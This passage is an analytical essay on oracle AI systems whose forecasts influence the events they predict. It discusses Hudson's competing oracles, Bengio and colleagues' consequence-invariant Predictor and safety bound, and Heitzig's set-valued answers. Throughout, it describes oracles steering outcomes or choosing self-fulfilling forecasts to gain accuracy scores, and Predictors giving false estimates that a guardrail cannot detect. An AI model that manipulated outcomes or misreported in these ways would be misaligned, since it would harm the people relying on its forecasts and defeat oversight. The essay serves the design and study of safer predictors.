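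A designer could instead use two oracles. One recommends a treatment and receives a reward if the patient survives. The other forecasts the outcome of that treatment and receives a score for accuracy. The two can have different information, because the second makes its forecast only after the doctors have committed to a treatment. But this arrangement again depends on a good measure of benefit.

Hudson tested competition in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could reward a model for influencing the choice of action. An ordinary model became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the benefit to its user stopped growing. With competition, both accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit kept rising. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one model also removed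 steering that the model had already learned, faster than training with no reward for influence did. These results support the theory in a very small simulated world. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that these incentives would be easy to build into pre-training, where the model's predictions don't affect the data.

### What the list of actions leaves out

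All these methods assume that the listed actions capture the reader's influence on the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a professor who asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant but not of each dish. The oracle can still influence which dish she orders. For example, if it predicts that she will not enjoy the meal, she may choose something cheap. Similarly, a depositor could withdraw her money quietly or tell her neighbours first, with different effects on the bank.

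Longer lists reduce the problem, and Hudson shows that the decision maker can search them by repeatedly comparing two halves, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions. But the list also has to include what other readers do. If ten depositors at a bank read the forecast, their decisions to withdraw or stay can combine in 1,024 ways. If only the number of withdrawals matters, eleven forecasts are enough, but each depositor then has to guess how many others will withdraw.

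Even when an oracle gives a forecast for every action the reader might take, her belief in a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed if she launches it this year. She works harder when the forecast is encouraging, so if she launches after reading a forecast $f$, she succeeds with probability $0.1+0.8f$. A forecast of 50 per cent remains correct after she reads it, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100 per cent raises her chance to 90 per cent and has an expected squared error of $0.1^2+0.09=0.10$. A forecast of zero lowers her chance to 10 per cent and has the same error. An oracle scored on squared error would therefore do better with either extreme forecast than with the correct one.

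Her action is the same in all three cases, so choosing launches at random would not remove this incentive. Competition between oracles would not remove it either. Suppose two oracles both report 50 per cent and she believes the more favourable forecast. If one raises its forecast to 60 per cent, her chance rises to 58 per cent, and that oracle beats its rival by $0.08^2-0.02^2=0.006$.

Her belief is also a recanting witness if the designer wants to reward the oracle for helping her decide whether to launch, but not for changing how hard she works. For that reward, her decision has to depend on the belief she forms after the real report, while her effort has to depend on the belief she would have formed after a default report. The designer can avoid this conflict by scoring the oracle only on how accurately it forecasts what would happen if she launched without reading any forecast. But Heitzig's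 objection then applies again, because people consult an oracle to be informed and influenced by its answer.

Sometimes the designer can add effort to the list, for example by asking about a launch with sixty hours of work a week. This works only if the founder can choose how much effort she makes and somebody can measure it. Morale is harder to include, because she cannot simply decide to be confident.

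A designer can test for such a route by randomising both the report and the action. For example, if a gloomy forecast makes doctors try less hard while giving the same treatment, death rates among patients who receive extra care will depend on which forecast their doctors read. If the rates are equal, the doctors' beliefs have no average effect beyond the choice of treatment, at least across the forecasts tested. The test would be feasible for a treatment that many patients receive, but not for a founder's decision to launch her company, which happens only once.

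## Keeping the influence and removing the incentive to exploit it

A designer can also let the oracle's report influence the outcome it predicts. People read the report and react, the oracle accounts for their reaction in its prediction, and the designer tries to ensure that training never favours a report because of the outcome it causes.

### What a report will cause

Suppose the operators of the bank's oracle want to know what share of banks would fail if every depositor received the warning. The answer is the earlier figure of 52 per cent, which does not depend on the share of depositors whom both reports would alarm. The operators can measure this figure by sending the warning to randomly chosen depositors. Nobody has to respond to two reports at once, so there is no recanting witness.

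Bengio and colleagues want their proposed predictor to answer questions of this kind. They treat each report as an intervention that changes the world, not as evidence about it. An oracle may send most of its warnings to depositors at weak banks, for example, but sending a warning does not make a sound bank weak. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a predictor that is asked about the effects of its own report to revise its beliefs about the future but not the past.

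Given a prior and a set of data, each possible report has exactly one predicted consequence. The prediction may be poor if nobody has ever sent a similar report, but its meaning is clear. Any ambiguity arises later, when somebody has to choose which report to send.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

An oracle that can predict the effects of its reports could also exploit those effects if training gave it an incentive to. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive. Bengio and colleagues separate the system into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, the ordinary code that decides what to release. The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Most of that dataset records what people said, so that the Predictor learns to explain their claims without having to treat them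 as true or imitate them.

Their central requirement is that the training objective, the rule for updating the Predictor and the choice among saved versions must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. For example, operators would break this requirement if they saved two versions of the bank's Predictor, tried each at a hundred banks and kept the one with the lower error. A version can achieve a low error by frightening depositors into making their banks' failure almost certain. The operators may compare the versions only on the fixed dataset.

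Under the rule, the Predictor can still learn from past records how depositors respond to messages, and use the same causal mechanisms to predict how they will respond to a new one. Bengio and colleagues suggest one construction that splits the training loss in two. The first part fits explanations to past data. The second applies those explanations to the future but blocks any learning signal from flowing back, so training cannot favor an explanation for producing convenient forecasts. A path-specific objective would score the oracle against an outcome its report had not influenced, whereas this Predictor forecasts the real outcome but is not rewarded for changing it.

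They also use symmetry to state the requirement formally. Suppose two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and share the same past. If swapping them would change how training treats a Predictor, then training prefers one of those futures. For example, suppose a marker on a line moves one step left or right each round. If the published probability of a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. To bring the marker to position 5 from either side of 0, the Predictor would have to push right at both −3 and 3. But a Predictor that respects mirror symmetry and pushes right at 3 must push left equally hard at −3, so it can't steer towards 5.

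It could still steer towards 0, which the mirror maps to itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a real problem has, which they do not analyse. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because an individual Predictor may make lopsided errors by accident.

The Scaffold is under no such restriction. It may withhold an answer because the answer would cause harm, as the guardrail described earlier does, provided it follows explicit criteria that people can audit. The system as a whole can therefore take consequences into account, but its designers have to write down which ones it considers and how.

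### The safety bound

Even without a reward for influence, training might produce a harmful Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is unlikely. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering.

The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the target probabilities. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when training begins from random settings, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

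$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The bound holds because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most the product on the right, and the overall probability is an average over the bands. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

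So the theorem depends on whether $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before serious harm followed. If one Predictor in a hundred made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that training without a signal about consequences has no direct way of finding these rare Predictors.

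They note that the theorem does not assume independent errors, but the calculation behind the tiny number does, and errors in a trained network can have a common cause. Suppose one Predictor in a hundred underestimates how many people any alarming message will upset. This bias could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous Predictors would then be one in a hundred. The paper's appendix similarly recognises that its estimate of rarity can break down if harmful errors correspond to changes that barely affect the loss.

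Neither number can be computed directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. The paper sets out requirements and theorems for a system that nobody has yet built. If the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$ fails, a weaker result still holds, that a Predictor approaches the safety of its target as computing power grows. This result does not guarantee the safety of the intermediate Predictors produced during training.

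Both results also assume that the target is safe behind the guardrail over a series of answers, which checking each answer separately does not establish. Suppose the guardrail blocks any report that raises the log-odds of a bank's failure by 0.5 or more, and the oracle sends ten reports that each raise them by 0.2. Every report passes, but if the effects add up, the chance of failure rises from 32 to about 78 per cent.

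Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, and interactions between several Predictors. They measure safety against the target probabilities, which could themselves miss a hazard that isn't evident from the data. For the bank, the main limitation is that a single accurate warning can start a run. The Predictor doesn't have to make any errors, let alone thousands of coordinated ones, so the guardrail is the only protection against such a run.

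### Retraining on outcomes that reports influenced

Once a bank has failed or survived, the operators may add the outcome to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. Bengio and colleagues permit this as long as the outcomes never feed back into the run that produced the old Predictor. They do not analyse a sequence of runs, so any claim about the effect of repeated retraining is an inference from their assumptions.

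The argument still holds for each run, because by the time the new run starts, the old reports are past events like any others in the records, and the new Predictor gains nothing from the effects of its own reports. If ten runs each start from fresh random settings and satisfy the assumptions, the chance that any of them produces a dangerous Predictor is at most ten times the bound for a single run.

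Starting from last year's trained Predictor would change this, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is a share among randomly initialised Predictors. The relevant share would instead be among Predictors that resemble last year's, and it could be much larger if last year's Predictor was already close to dangerous.

The operators could also bring back selection for consequences without noticing. Suppose several teams build Predictors, and each year the bank regulator renews the contract of whichever team had the lowest error the year before. No single training run rewards influence, but over the years the contracts go to teams whose forecasts make outcomes easier to predict. A strict reading of the requirement forbids this too, because the regulator is choosing among Predictors by error measured after deployment.

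Incomplete records cause another problem. In the earlier example where half of the past reports were warnings, 42 per cent of banks failed overall. A new Predictor that knew which report each depositor had read could separate this into 52 and 32 per cent, but one without that information might take 42 per cent as the normal rate. Rubi and Johannes point out that operators who really want an answer tend to rephrase the question and ask again. The original forecast may then be recorded as unread, although everybody had read the answer to the rephrased question.

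Even complete records contain little evidence about reports the oracle rarely sends. An oracle that has sent only warnings for years has no recent data on bulletins, so its successor has to rely on older records or on its prior. Sending the bulletin in a few randomly chosen weeks would provide the missing data.

Careless retraining can settle on an accurate forecast that causes more bank failures than another accurate forecast would. Suppose that a published forecast below 30 per cent alarms 10 per cent of depositors, while any higher forecast alarms 80 per cent. The operators start by publishing the 32 per cent failure rate they observed after bulletins, and each year after that they publish the previous year's rate. The forecast of 32 per cent alarms 80 per cent of depositors, so 52 per cent of the banks fail. The next year's forecast of 52 per cent also alarms 80 per cent, so 52 per cent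 fail again, and the forecast is correct every year from then on. Had the operators started with 24 per cent, that forecast would have alarmed only 10 per cent of depositors, and the failure rate would have stayed at 24 per cent.

### Forecasts that stay correct when people read them

The forecasts of 24 and 52 per cent are both self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct after people have read it. If $g(q)$ is the probability of the event once the oracle has published the forecast $q$, a self-consistent forecast satisfies

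$$g(q)=q.$$

Heitzig credits Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), and separately Herbert Simon (1954), with proving that such forecasts exist under suitable conditions. All three used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to answer earlier writers who had argued that public predictions of social events were impossible. For a single probability, the idea is that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right must cross the diagonal somewhere.

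If people's reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose forecast risk of failure is 40 per cent or more, and that 10 per cent of rescued banks fail, compared with 52 per cent of the others. A forecast of 39 per cent is then 13 points too low, and a forecast of 40 per cent is 30 points too high. Bengio and colleagues say that the Scaffold can then release the forecast with roughly the smallest error. Among whole percentages that is 39 per cent, so the banks are not rescued, and 42 more in every hundred fail than if the oracle had published the less accurate forecast of 40 per cent.

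When several forecasts are self-consistent, the oracle has a similar choice. If it publishes 52 per cent instead of 24 per cent, 28 more banks in every hundred fail, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either number. Rubi and Johannes observe that we would like the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for humanity. But to do so reliably, it would need to understand and share human values, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

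Letting the score determine which forecast the oracle reports is no safer. In their example, an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the oracle reports 80 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance if it reports 30. An oracle that maximises its expected score reports 80, because the outcome is then easier to predict, with an expected squared error of 0.16 instead of 0.21. If the event is a bank failure, the oracle reports the forecast that makes the failure more likely.

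Rubi and Johannes think training may instead produce an oracle that reports its honest estimate, since this takes less calculation than working out which report would score best. Such an oracle would not favor 80 or 30 over the other, but it has to report one of them, and nobody knows what would determine which. They also suggest that self-consistent forecasts will tend to look good to their readers, because people will not follow a forecast that says their own action will end badly. They mention exceptions such as selling shares when you expect the price to fall. A bank run has the same structure, since each depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too.

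In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the Scaffold makes this choice using criteria that people have written down and audited. The criteria the design allows include the training loss, calibration on the fixed dataset, standing tests, the size of the gap between $q$ and $g(q)$, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. For the bank, both forecasts have a gap of zero, but a criterion based on the number of failures selects 24 per cent. For the regulator, minimising the gap selects a forecast of 39 per cent, while minimising failures selects one of 40 per cent or more. Someone has to decide in advance which criterion takes priority. Auditing makes that decision visible, but it still determines how many banks fail.

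### An oracle that answers with a set

Heitzig wants to keep the forecast's influence but remove the oracle's freedom to choose among self-consistent answers. In his proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set it reports.

Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set $C$. A set with one member is an ordinary forecast, so $f(\{q\})=g(q)$. The empty set stands for a refusal to answer, and $f(\emptyset)$ is the baseline, the probability when people receive no information. In the bank example, we treat the routine bulletin as a refusal, so the baseline is 0.32. We assume depositors who read several numbers react to the highest.

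Requiring $f(C)$ to belong to $C$, so that the true probability is one of the announced values, is not enough to determine a single answer. The sets $\{0.24\}$ and $\{0.52\}$ both meet this requirement, and neither contains a smaller set that does, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but announcing that set gives no information.

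Heitzig's stronger requirement starts from the fact that a reader may narrow the answer down. Someone who reads "24 or 52 per cent" may decide to believe only the 52. He therefore asks that the set contain every probability that could result from a reader adopting some part of it, and nothing else. In symbols,

$$C=F(C),\qquad F(C)=\{f(C'):C'\subseteq C\}.$$

Adding values to $C$ gives readers more parts to adopt, so $F(C)$ never shrinks. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an operator with this property has a smallest set satisfying $F(C)=C$ if the possible answers form a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The subsets of the numbers from 0 to 1, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice. The oracle reports the smallest solution.

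For the bank, the calculation begins with the empty set and applies $F$ repeatedly:

1. The only part of the empty set is itself, so the first result is the baseline, $\{0.32\}$.
2. A reader may now ignore the answer, which gives 0.32, or believe it, which gives 0.52. The set becomes $\{0.32,0.52\}$.
3. Believing 0.52, or both numbers, also gives 0.52. Nothing new appears, and the calculation stops.

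The oracle announces "32 or 52 per cent", and 52 per cent of the banks fail. It never considers 24 per cent, because no sequence of reactions leads there from the baseline.

Every value of $f$ in this procedure concerns a single announcement, so the method needs no cross-world quantity. The rule treats high and low probabilities alike, so asking about survival instead of failure gives an equivalent answer. When the values approach a limit without reaching it, Heitzig restricts answers to closed sets, which include their limits.

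### The founder's three forecasts

In Heitzig's version of the founder's question, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, because a forecast slightly above or below either of them produces a probability closer to it. 0.8 is unstable. A forecast just below it produces a slightly lower probability, so if the oracle repeatedly published the latest probability, the forecast would drift down to 0.1. If it started just above 0.8, it would rise to 0.9.

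Without an answer, the founder succeeds with probability 0.4. On Heitzig's formula, a forecast of 0.4 leads to a probability of about 0.31, a forecast of 0.31 to about 0.23, and so on towards 0.1. His formula also covers sets. An ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards 0.4. If the answer has midpoint $m$ and width $w$, her probability of success is

$$f(C)=(1-0.6w)\,g(m)+0.6w\times0.4.$$

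The least answer contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both are self-consistent. Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, which starts the calculation from the baseline and all the self-consistent forecasts. This gives the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

A set with isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig considers allowing only intervals. He proves that, under two conditions, the least answer is then the interval between the baseline and a self-consistent forecast. First, the probability of the event must respond continuously to a single forecast and never fall when the forecast rises. Second, announcing a range must never lead to a probability outside those that its individual values would produce. An oracle would reach the self-consistent forecast by starting at the baseline and repeatedly publishing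 the latest result, so nobody needs to calculate reactions to sets.

The founder does not quite meet the second condition. Forecasts between 0.95 and 1 lead individually to probabilities of at least 0.933, but announcing that whole range leads to about 0.927. Her least interval is still 0.10 to 0.40, because every announcement within that interval leads to a probability inside it. (Heitzig blames the isolated points on such overshooting. But in this example the overshooting happens near the top of the scale, far from the points, and his appendix shows that they can appear without it.)

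He rejects the simpler idea of ending the interval at the nearest stable forecast. If the baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, but repeated forecasts starting at 0.6 would fall to 0.1.

### How much the answer helps, and who chooses it

A founder who would launch only if her chance of success were above one half can use the answer "0.10 to 0.40", but not "0.10 to 0.90", which includes chances both above and below one half. She can still learn from the wider range that success is likely if she and her investors all expect it, which may be useful if she is trying to persuade them. Heitzig suggests that an automated guardrail could also use a range of probabilities for a harm to decide whether to release an answer, block it or refer it to someone. If the ranges were often as wide as 0.10 to 0.90, the guardrail would refer many answers.

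An announced set has only one actual effect, however many values it contains. Heitzig calculates that the founder succeeds with probability 0.41 after hearing "0.10 to 0.90". Applying his formula to "0.10 to 0.40" gives 0.22:

$$0.82\times0.185+0.18\times0.4\approx0.22.$$

She would have had a 40 per cent chance of success without any answer, so the rule meant to commit the oracle to as little as possible nearly halves that chance. The choice between the least answer and the even-handed one makes a large difference to her company, and Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

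The oracle's reports depend on the baseline as well as the lattice (the collection of allowed answers), though he describes the lattice as the construction's only free choice. The baseline depends on how the oracle declines to answer. With interval answers and the reactions assumed above, the three kinds of silence discussed earlier lead to very different reports.

| What counts as no answer | Baseline | Oracle's answer | Banks that then fail |
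|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle never existed | 22% | 22 to 24% | 24% |
| A routine bulletin | 32% | 32 to 52% | 52% |
| Unexplained silence | 44% | 44 to 52% | 52% |

A designer who knew this could cause or prevent a run by choosing what counted as no answer. Discretion has moved from the oracle to the designer, which is still an improvement if the main worry is an oracle with hidden goals, because people can inspect a general rule before the oracle sees any particular question. The designer also cannot easily adjust a single rule to get a preferred result on thousands of different questions.

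The oracle loses its discretion only if its estimates of $f$ are honest, and most of them concern announcements that it never makes. Suppose the baseline is 22 per cent, and the Predictor falsely reports that a forecast of 22 per cent would lead 52 per cent of banks to fail. The least interval is then 22 to 52 per cent. The oracle announces it, depositors react to the higher number, and 52 per cent of the banks fail, which matches the Predictor's estimate for that announcement. With an honest estimate, the oracle would have announced 22 to 24 per cent, and only 24 per cent would have failed. Nobody discovers the false report, because the oracle never announces 22 per cent as a single figure.

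Heitzig lists how to estimate $f$ for unmade reports as an open question. He proposes training the Predictor on accuracy alone and letting no learning signal pass back through the search for the answer, much as Bengio and colleagues do. That would remove the reward for such a false claim but would not reveal one that arose by accident. To test the claim, the operators would have to publish the forecast of 22 per cent for some randomly chosen banks and count how many fail.
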